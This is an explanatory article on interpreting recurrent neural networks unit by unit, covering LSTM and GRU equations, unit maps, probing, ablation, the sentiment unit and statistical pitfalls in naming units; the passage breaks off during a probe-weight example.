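# Interpreting recurrent neural networks unit by unit

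## Recurrent networks and what a unit map claims

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a meter, and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Each position in the list is a unit, also called a neuron, cell or node in the literature. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, but nobody specifies in advance what any unit should represent. To find out, researchers examine the units after training and draw up a unit map, a table or picture that assigns pieces of knowledge to units. A map might label one unit as tracking whether the subject of a sentence is plural and another as counting the characters in a line.

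Recurrent networks have long been used to forecast time series such as electricity demand, the subject of *An overview and comparative analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). Engineers also use them in control, where a controller may need to retain information that its sensors no longer provide. Researchers use them as models of the brain, and *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) compared a recurrent network with human subjects. In language modelling, they were largely displaced by transformers, which access earlier words directly. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV have since matched or exceeded the performance of transformers of equal size, according to *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), which also tested several interpretability methods on these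 designs.

### The plain recurrent network

The simplest design has one equation, given here in the form used by PyTorch's *RNN* page, part of the documentation of a common machine-learning library, with its two bias terms merged:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, a vector of $m$ numbers, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of $n$ numbers, one per unit. The state usually starts at zero. $W$ is an $n \times m$ matrix of input weights, $U$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of recurrent weights, and $b$ is a vector of $n$ constants. $\tanh$ squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. $U_{jk}$ is the weight with which unit $k$ at one step influences unit $j$ at the next. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step.

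A plain unit recomputes its whole value at every step, so it is poorly suited to storing information for long. It is also hard to train to do so, because training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a recurrent weight and by the slope of the squashing function. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) shows that with the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25, the signal shrinks exponentially along any path through the network as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value.

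### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a unit that feeds its own value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so that the value stays put. On its own this did not work well. A single incoming weight had to store some inputs and shut out later ones, and a single outgoing weight had to deliver the stored value at one moment and keep it from disturbing other units at the next. They therefore added gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them. The result was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In the form on PyTorch's *LSTM* page, again with merged biases, the equations are:

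$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The vector $c_t$ is the cell state, the LSTM's separate memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate value $g_t$ enters the cell state, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the previous cell state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state $h_t$. Each $W$, $U$ and $b$ has the same shape as in the plain network.

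The 1997 version of the LSTM had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe how the gate was added later, which let the network reset its own memory. They also compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the output squashing function were its most critical parts.

A hypothetical LSTM unit stores a positive value for a plural noun and a negative value for a singular one. The network reads "boys near Pat" and must then predict either "greet" or "greets". Before the first step, the unit's cell state holds a leftover value of 0.30.

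| Step | Word | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $o$ | Cell state $c$ | Hidden state $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boys | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.870 | 0.035 |
| 2 | near | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.856 | 0.035 |
| 3 | Pat | 0.98 | 0.03 | −0.80 | 0.95 | 0.814 | 0.638 |

At "boys" the forget gate clears most of the old value and the input gate lets the new one in, so the cell state becomes 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.870. It barely changes at "near", ending at 0.856. "Pat" is singular and produces a candidate of −0.80, but the input gate is nearly shut, so the cell state falls only to 0.98 × 0.856 − 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.814. The output gate opens at the same step, because the next word is the verb, and the hidden state jumps to 0.95 × tanh(0.814) = 0.638. With the forget gate at 0.5 in the last two steps, the cell state would have ended at 0.195. Even a forget gate at 0.98 loses half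 the stored value in about 34 steps, so keeping a value for hundreds of steps requires a gate much closer to 1.

Trained networks contain units of this kind. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network with two layers of 650 units that had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Two units in the upper layer, one for singular subjects and one for plural, stored the subject's number, held it across an intervening noun and output it just before the verb. Their one departure from the ideal pattern was that the input gate had closed only partly, rather than fully, at the step right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay may help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

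### What counts as a unit

In a plain recurrent network the choice is easy, since a unit has only one value per step. An LSTM unit has two. Other units receive only its hidden state, while the cell state passes from one step to the next inside the unit itself. (Some versions add "peephole" connections from the cell state to the gates, but these too normally stay within the unit.)

The two values can differ considerably. In the example above, $h$ was close to zero for two steps while the unit held the one fact the network needed. The cell state also has no fixed bounds, because an LSTM can keep its old value in full and add to it. If a unit counts upwards, the difference between 4 and 8 is clear in $c$, but in $h$ both come out at almost exactly the value of the output gate. However, in an LSTM without peepholes, a value in $c$ that the output gate never lets out has no effect on the rest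 of the network. A map of $c$ is therefore better for finding what a unit stores, and a map of $h$ for finding what it passes on.

This matters because output gates do not seem to simply stay open. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) recorded how often each gate in their trained LSTMs was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, but no output gate consistently revealed or consistently blocked its unit. In their visualizations, they coloured text by $\tanh(c)$, the squashed memory before the output gate acts on it.

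Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron more broadly, as a single dimension of the output of any network component, which would make every gate value a neuron too. Two maps of the same network may disagree only because they describe different quantities, so a map has to specify which of these it describes.

### The GRU and the number of recurrent matrices

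The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, returns to a single state vector. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed it as a simpler relative of the LSTM. With biases added, their equations are:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$n_t = \tanh(W_n x_t + U_n (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_n)$$
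$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot n_t$$

In a GRU, the update gate $z_t$ sets the mixture of old state and new candidate $n_t$, so a unit can keep more of its old state only by taking in less of the candidate. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. A GRU has no output gate or separate cell state, so the hidden state $h$ is both the memory and what the other units receive. A GRU unit is one coordinate of $h$.

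Two differences between GRU definitions can mislead a reader of unit maps. The first is only notation. In the equations above, an update gate near 1 preserves the old value, but in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), a value near 1 overwrites it. The second difference changes the computation. According to its *GRU* page, PyTorch multiplies by the reset gate after applying the matrix $U_n$, for efficiency, whereas Cho and colleagues multiply before. A closed reset gate on unit $k$ therefore has a different effect in each version. In Cho and colleagues' version, it blocks what unit $k$ sends to every unit's candidate, while in PyTorch's it blocks what unit $k$ receives from all the others.

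Gates improve results on some tasks. On one set of raw speech recordings, Chung and colleagues measured a test error (average negative log-probability, lower being better) of 6.44 for plain units, 3.59 for GRUs and 2.70 for LSTMs, with roughly equal parameter counts. On music, the three had similar errors.

Gates complicate interpretation because the connection from unit $k$ to unit $j$ is no longer a single number. In a layer of 650 units, a plain network has one recurrent matrix, $U$, with 422,500 weights. A GRU has three, $U_r$, $U_z$ and $U_n$, with 1,267,500 weights in total, and an LSTM has four, $U_i$, $U_f$, $U_o$ and $U_g$, with 1,690,000. In an LSTM, unit $k$ may raise unit $j$'s candidate value while also closing the input gate that would have let that value in. A diagram with a single line between the two units can therefore show only one of the four weights or a combination of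 them.

### Five claims behind one entry

The map entry "unit 12: plural subject" means at least that the unit's activity correlates with the property, so that over a body of text its value tends to be higher when the subject is plural. The entry can also mean that the property can be decoded from the unit. In that case a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity, uses the unit's value to predict whether the subject of a new sentence is plural, and does so better than a suitable baseline.

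Correlation and decodability do not imply each other. A unit that is 0 for singular subjects and +1 or −1, equally often, for plural ones has no linear correlation with number, yet a probe that squares its value is always right. Conversely, a slight correlation over a million words can be highly significant statistically and still be nearly useless for guessing the number of any one subject. Decodability also depends on the probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines it relative to a given representation, a given family of probes and a given tolerance for error.

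Neither claim is about what the network does with the unit. The network uses the unit for number if changing the unit's value changes the output where number matters. The unit is necessary if the network fails at the task without it, which researchers test by ablation, fixing the unit's activity at zero or its mean. It is sufficient if its value alone determines the number the network uses, so that setting it to its "plural" level in a singular sentence makes the network choose a plural verb.

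A network with two units is enough to show how far decoding can be from use. It reads a noun and a verb, as in "boys shout" or "boy whispers", and has to report whether the action is loud. Unit 1 ends at 0.9 for a plural noun and −0.9 for a singular one. Unit 2 ends at 0.8 for a loud verb and −0.8 for a quiet one. The output is the probability of "loud":

$$p = \sigma(0 \cdot h^1 + 4 \cdot h^2)$$

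where the superscripts number the units. A probe on unit 1 recovers the noun's number every time. For "boys shout" the output is $\sigma(3.2)$, about 0.96, and it remains 0.96 if unit 1 is set to zero, to −0.9 or to anything else. In a recurrent network the zero in the output equation is not quite enough to guarantee this, because unit 1 could still act on unit 2 at the next step and reach the output that way. The recurrent weights from unit 1 to unit 2 have to be zero as well.

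*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a subtler case, a toy model that holds a label equally likely to be 0 or 1. It scores the two possible answers as 0 and the label minus 2. The second score is therefore always −2 or −1, so the model answers "0" every time. The label is in the model's state and affects its scores, but never changes its answer. Whether the model "uses" the label depends on whether use means affecting the scores or the answer, and anyone who reports use in a unit map should state which they mean.

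Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model's sentence vectors with 82.79 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.93 per cent for the same design trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. In a further comparison, replacing pretrained word vectors with random ones at the start of training cut the accuracy from 82.48 to 61.40 per cent, so much of the tense information evidently came from the pretrained vectors. The probes used whole sentence vectors, but it is hard to see why a single unit could not also encode information that the task does not require.

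A network can also depend on a unit that carries no information about a property by itself, which is a bigger problem for unit maps than for probes of a whole layer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a network can use a property only if the property is extractable from its representations. This is true of a whole representation but not of single units. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the subject is plural exactly when the values match. Neither unit alone carries any information about number, yet a network that compares them gets every case right and depends on both. A map made by probing units one at a time would not link either unit to number.

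Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests too. In that last network, both units are necessary and neither is sufficient. If two units hold identical copies of the number and the output adds them up, the network uses both, but removing either one causes no errors. Necessity also depends on the task. The two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found were necessary for agreement across an intervening noun, but not when the subject and verb were close together.

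Most entries in published maps rest on the weaker kinds of evidence. Sajjad and colleagues compared twelve kinds of methods for interpreting units, and only two, ablation and a method that attributes predictions to units, tied the interpretation to the model's predictions.

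## Naming units from their activity

The oldest way to name units requires only a trained network and some text. A researcher runs the text through the network and colours each character by one unit's value there, for instance from red at −1 to blue at +1. If the colour changes with something recognisable, such as quotation marks, the researcher names the unit after it. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) introduced a variant, top-k contexts, which replaces the coloured text with a list of the contexts in which a GRU unit is most active.

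### Cells that follow lines, quotes and indentation

Karpathy and colleagues applied the colouring method to networks that read text one character at a time and predict the next character. They trained LSTMs on two texts, *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters, and the source code of the Linux kernel, with 6.2 million. The LSTMs had one, two or three layers and came in four sizes. The single-layer versions had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, which corresponds to between about 50,000 and 1.3 million weights. They also trained plain networks and GRUs of matching size, but the cells they named come from their best LSTMs.

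One cell has a high value at the start of each line that declines slowly until the line ends, so its value shows how far into the line the network is. Other cells switch on inside quotations, inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside comments and strings of code. Another becomes more active as the code is indented more deeply.

The quote cell is the most surprising of these because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Training carried the error signal back through at most 100 characters, so it could never directly connect a closing quotation mark with an opening one further away than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the LSTM equations do not depend on how many characters have passed, so a cell that holds its value until a quotation mark arrives follows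 the same rule at character 200 as at character 50. The forget gate does have to stay very close to 1. At 0.999, with nothing to refresh the value, 79 per cent of it would remain after 230 steps.

The gate statistics are consistent with this. Some forget gates were almost always above 0.9, but the researchers found none that were consistently below 0.1, which would mean a cell that discards its past at every step. In every model, the first layer's gates mostly stayed at intermediate values, unlike those in the other layers, and Karpathy and colleagues say they struggle to explain why. In the first layer of a GRU, the reset gates were almost never fully open and the update gates were rarely near 0, which in their notation means that the layer made little use of its previous state.

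To test whether the networks used what these cells appeared to store, Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM was distinctly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, beyond the 20-gram model's range. On closing braces in the kernel code, the LSTM was only slightly ahead when the matching opening brace was within 20 characters. Its lead grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. These results show that the network as a whole carries information over these distances, but not that the line-length cell carries it, because the researchers did not switch the cell off to see whether the advantage disappeared.

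### How many cells are readable

The figure of 5 per cent often quoted with these results comes from a May 2015 blog essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, not from the paper. In the essay, Karpathy (2015) wrote that a large portion of cells did nothing interpretable and that about 5 per cent had learned interesting and interpretable algorithms. That would be about 26 units in a layer of 512. The essay gives no count and no criterion for interpretability, so the figure is best taken as an experienced person's impression.

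The essay's examples come from a network trained on Wikipedia's source text. One unit is active inside web addresses. Another is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but it switches on only after the second bracket, so something else in the network presumably registers the first. A third changes steadily from the start of a link to its end. Karpathy chose these units because they looked interesting, and he called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is largely distributed. The essay's pictures show the hidden state $h$, while the paper's show $\tanh(c)$.

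Looking at all of a network's units, rather than a selection, gives a less tidy impression. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) includes a plot of all 15 units of a small GRU that had learned to solve arithmetic problems written out in words. Two units changed sharply whenever the running calculation switched from adding to subtracting. Judging by the plot, either could have been named "subtraction mode", but the output weights showed that only one of them had much influence on the answer. Another unit responded to a minus sign and seemed to do other things as well. The paper compares this kind of inspection to searching for a needle in a haystack, and points out that it misses anything spread over several units.

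Larger networks also produce too many activations to read by eye. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, plotted four of the 500 units in an LSTM that completes database queries. One seemed to dip at spaces, another seemed to rise there, and a third seemed to be active within the words "FROM" and "table". They call these observations guesses on a small string. A network of 128 units reading the Linux text would produce almost 800 million coloured characters. Their solution is to write each guess as a small function, such as one that returns 1 on the letters of "SELECT" and 0 elsewhere, and have a computer measure how well each unit matches it. Probes and rankings are based on the same idea.

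### LSTMVis: from one passage to others like it

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) still relies on a human reader but automates the search. It plots each unit's value as a line above the text. The user marks a span, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool then selects the units whose value reaches the threshold at every word of the span. If too many qualify, the user can raise the threshold, or also require the units to be below it on the word just before or just after the span.

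Next the tool looks for other passages with the same pattern. For each one, it finds the units that are on throughout, and it ranks the passages by how many of these units are in the user's selection. It breaks ties in favor of the passage with fewer additional units, and then by passage length. It shows the user the top 50.

Suppose the selection is units 4, 9, 17 and 30. A passage with units 4, 9, 17 and 52 on has three matches and one extra, so it ranks above a passage with the same three matches and three extras. But a passage with all four matches and 40 extras would rank above both, because extras count only in a tie. The threshold also counts a unit as on only when its activation is high enough. A unit that drops to −0.9 throughout every noun phrase therefore counts as off, although it marks noun phrases as reliably as one that rises to 0.9.

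Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested parentheses. When they selected text at the fourth level of nesting, the tool found other passages at that level. They then tried it on an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, which varied in length and first word. Selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

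A list of 50 good matches does not show how many noun phrases lack the pattern, and Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis. So they checked separately, by computing the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and projecting these sets onto a plane. The two kinds of phrase were largely separated.

However, a set of units separated them, not a single one. They report that single units with a clear meaning were rare in text and biological sequences, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Music was the exception. In an LSTM trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. Karpathy's best examples also involve things with a clear start and end, which may be part of why they were so easy to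 see.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, described a unit that appeared to track much more than punctuation. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input alters the effect of the recurrent weights, with a single layer of 4,096 units. It was trained for about a month only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

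Radford and colleagues then used the network to classify reviews as positive or negative. They ran each review through it, took $\tanh(c)$ for all 4,096 units at the end, and trained a logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum, on these values. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. When they inspected the remaining weights, one unit stood out. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

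A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units. An earlier method trained on labelled reviews had reached 91.87 per cent, and the best result at the time was 94.09 per cent. Radford and colleagues concluded that a single number represented almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

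They also had the network generate reviews with the unit fixed at one value throughout. At +1 it wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, though these sometimes included favourable sentences. They note that the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, which might account for this. They give sample reviews rather than a count, but the samples show that changing the unit changed what the network wrote, which colouring text by the unit's activity cannot show.

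Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the unit using the original network's weights. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. These are the percentages of reviews classified correctly:

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
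| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short film reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. On all four datasets, the other 4,095 units together gave higher accuracy than the sentiment unit alone.

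Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 2 per cent of such draws would include the sentiment unit, so its presence cannot explain the result. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the sentiment unit, though, because it used the Stanford reviews, where the gap between using one unit and using all of them is widest, and because it compared classifiers with 100 adjustable weights to one with a single weight. Many units that each carry a little information about sentiment can together make a good classifier, even if none of them would be called a sentiment unit.

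The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both sets of figures show that a single unit is nearly sufficient for reading off the label on IMDB. It is less adequate on the short reviews in the Stanford set, where using the unit alone produces about 39 per cent more errors than using all the units, compared with 11 per cent more on IMDB. The unit is not necessary for reading off the label, because the same information exists elsewhere in the network. If Radford and colleagues meant that sentiment was stored only in this unit, they were wrong.

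It remains open whether the network needs the unit for its own task. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it from the input of a separate classifier, which they then retrained, and left the network itself intact. Their result therefore does not contradict the writing experiment, in which the unit clearly had an effect. (For later language models, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment as a direction in the network's activity.)

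The name "sentiment unit" may also be too broad. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, and the accuracy of a classifier using every unit's final value fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to guessing. When they averaged each unit's values over the whole review instead, accuracy was still 89.13 per cent. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten lowered the final-state classifier's accuracy to 50.30 per cent. This test used all the units together, so it does not isolate the sentiment unit, but "sentiment of the latest words" fits these results better than "sentiment of the review".

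### Chance matches among thousands of units

A search through 4,096 units is likely to find one that seems to track a feature, even if none does. If a unit is on or off at random in each of twelve passages, six inside quotations and six outside, the probability that it matches the quotations perfectly is 1 in $2^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096. A layer of 4,096 such units would contain one perfect "quote unit" on average, or two if units that are on only outside quotations also count. A researcher who would accept any of 20 patterns can expect about 40 matches.

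More text solves this quickly if the passages are independent. With 30 passages instead of twelve, the expected number of perfect matches in that last case falls from 40 to about 0.00015. Successive characters, however, are not independent. A unit with a forget gate near 1 changes slowly, so a coloured page of 3,000 characters may contain only a handful of separate occasions on which it could have failed to match its name. A page therefore provides the least evidence about the units that look most impressive on it, those that stay on for a long time.

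*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) shows how much correcting for the number of comparisons can matter. Knauer and Rodner examined a network for tabular data, not a recurrent one, on four hospital prediction tasks. For each task, they looked for the unit that best matched a single diagnostic category, then adjusted the significance of that match for the number of unit–category pairs they had searched. Two of the four matches remained significant. One of the other two had an adjusted p-value of 1.00, even though the unit had the highest possible score on their measure of how strongly a unit stands out for a category. That score compares units only with one another, so some unit must rank first for every category.

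The number of possible names matters as well as the number of units. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming as a search for the concept that best agrees with a unit on a sample of $n$ examples. If the measure is the share of examples on which the two agree, and there are $K$ candidate names, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured agreement is within

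$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043 for a single name fixed in advance and 0.073 for a choice among 1,000. Applying the same argument to a search over 4,096 units as well gives 0.097. Ten times as many examples would reduce that to 0.031. The formula assumes independent examples, so for running text $n$ is smaller than the number of characters. Yan and colleagues also propose a check on stability, which is to resample the examples many times, name the unit afresh each time, and report the set of names that keep coming up.

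Resampling the same text cannot reveal that the text was too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most activated each unit they examined in a transformer, a procedure close to top-k contexts. Among questions from Quora, one unit's top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and in novels, they described people handling documents and other objects. Across four collections of text, the units examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

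They also tested how easily people see patterns. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82 per cent of those for random combinations of units, and 14 per cent of the random sets. In another 38 per cent of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern. Top sentences for a unit therefore show a pattern more often than random sentences do, but this is no evidence that the single unit is the right thing to name, because random combinations of units show patterns about as often.

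Another control is to repeat the search on an untrained network of the same design. Two studies of transformers got different results from this control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) rated features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features, and found similar ratings for trained and randomised models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual dimensions of three models. In the untrained versions of two of them, none of 175 features reached the study's threshold for discovery, and in the third 11 did. Single units may therefore be less prone to this illusion than autoencoder features. Neither study covers recurrent networks, though, and the control takes little enough compute to run each time.

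The sentiment unit holds up well against most of these worries. Its accuracy was measured on test reviews not used to set the threshold, and Donnelly and Roegiest found it predictive on three further datasets. When they trained a new network from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its sign reversed, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Fresh text has to include cases that could prove a name wrong, and a list of a unit's strongest activations leaves most of these out. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every picture that activates it fits both "pet" and "animal", so choosing between the names requires the inactive pictures, which show animals that are not pets. Dividing the number of pictures where the name applies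 and the unit is active by the number where at least one of these is true gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of this kind and found that only five, including this ratio and correlation, reliably penalised names that were too broad or too narrow.

The informative cases for a supposed quote unit would be apostrophes, nested quotations, and an opening quotation mark that the author forgot to close. If the unit stays on for three paragraphs after the unclosed mark, it is tracking quotation marks rather than speech.

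## Scoring and ranking units

When researchers colour text, they pick a unit and then name what it represents. A scoring method instead computes one number for every unit and sorts the units by it, so it can cover thousands of units without a human reader. Researchers have applied four main kinds of score to recurrent networks. Two of them, correlations and probe weights, rank units by how strongly they relate to a property that someone has labelled in the text, such as part of speech. The other two, agreement between networks and responses to artificial inputs, need no labels and rank units by how much they seem to matter, whatever they represent.

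### Correlation with a labelled property

Let $a_{t,j}$ be the value of unit $j$ at step $t$, and let $y_t$ be the value of the property there. The correlation score of the unit is

$$\rho_j = \frac{\sum_t (a_{t,j}-\bar a_j)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{t,j}-\bar a_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average over the text. The score runs from −1 to 1. Its sign means little, because flipping the sign of an LSTM unit's stored value, along with the weights that produce it and those that read it, leaves every prediction unchanged. It therefore makes sense to rank units by the absolute value.

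Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, computed this score for LSTM language models with 64 units, trained on grammatically annotated sentences in many languages, using the number of words read so far as the property. Some cell states tracked this number, but no hidden state or gate tracked it strongly. One would expect this pattern from a counter.

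A correlation score suits sentence length, which is a number, but parts of speech have no natural order, so each would need its own yes-or-no property. Qian and colleagues instead trained a classifier on all 64 values together. It generally predicted a word's grammatical properties best from the input and forget gates and worst from the cell state, which compares parts of the LSTM but does not rank units. They also correlated each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree with the average of the 64 values. The highest correlation was 0.335, for forget gates in Norwegian, which they did not consider strong. However, an average can hide a relationship with depth, because units that rise with depth and units that fall cancel out.

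One of their checks, shuffling the words of a sentence, is worth copying. A unit in the English model that responded to determiners such as "a" still did so after the shuffling, so it apparently responded to the word itself rather than its place in a phrase.

### The weights of a regularised probe

A probe can score all the units at once. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier to predict a label $l_i$, such as "verb", from the vector $z_i$ of unit values at word $i$. Training minimised

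$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Here $\theta_l$ holds one weight per unit for label $l$. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute weights. The third, the L2 penalty, sums their squares, which spreads weight over units that behave alike. The combination is called an "elastic net".

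For a single label, the units with the largest absolute weights rank first. For a task with many labels, Dalvi and colleagues took each label's top units until their weights made up a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding new units to the list as they appeared. If a label's absolute weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, its first unit accounts for 50 per cent of the total and its first two for 80 per cent.

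They ranked the units of LSTM translation models, whose encoders had 2,000 units, and of LSTM language models. The probes learned from 20,000 sentences, with about 4,000 more for testing. To check the rankings, the researchers kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of units. They first set the other units to zero in the finished probe, and then trained a new probe on the selected units alone. These are the percentages of words whose part of speech the probes predicted correctly:

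| Network and language | All units | Top 10%, rest zeroed | Bottom 10%, rest zeroed | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, German | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

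The columns with zeroed units show a large gap, but this is weak evidence because the ranking comes from the probe's own weights, and removing the units with the largest weights is almost bound to hurt that probe. The new probes are a better test, and they show a smaller gap. In the English translation model, the 200 lowest-ranked units still gave 80.6 per cent. Information about part of speech was spread widely over the units, though not evenly.

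Some labels were concentrated in far fewer units than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the units that made up the first 25 per cent of each label's weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units each, the full stop fewer than ten, and names of months only a couple. The ten words that most activated one unit were the names of nine months and "presidential".

A baseline that guessed each word's most common part of speech, without using the network, was right 91.6 per cent of the time in English. The probe on all units of the translation model beat this by 1.9 points, but the probe on the top 10 per cent of units fell short of it. In two French cases, even the probe on all units did worse than the baseline. A list of "part-of-speech units" may therefore consist largely of units that help to identify the word.

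### How two good units can lose their rank

Suppose units A and B always have the same value, +1 or −1, which matches the number of the subject in 90 per cent of sentences. Unit C, also +1 or −1, matches in 85 per cent, and its errors are independent of theirs. Singular and plural subjects are equally common. In a logistic probe, the best weight for such a unit that is right with probability $q$ is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which gives 1.73 for C and a total of 2.20 for A and B combined.

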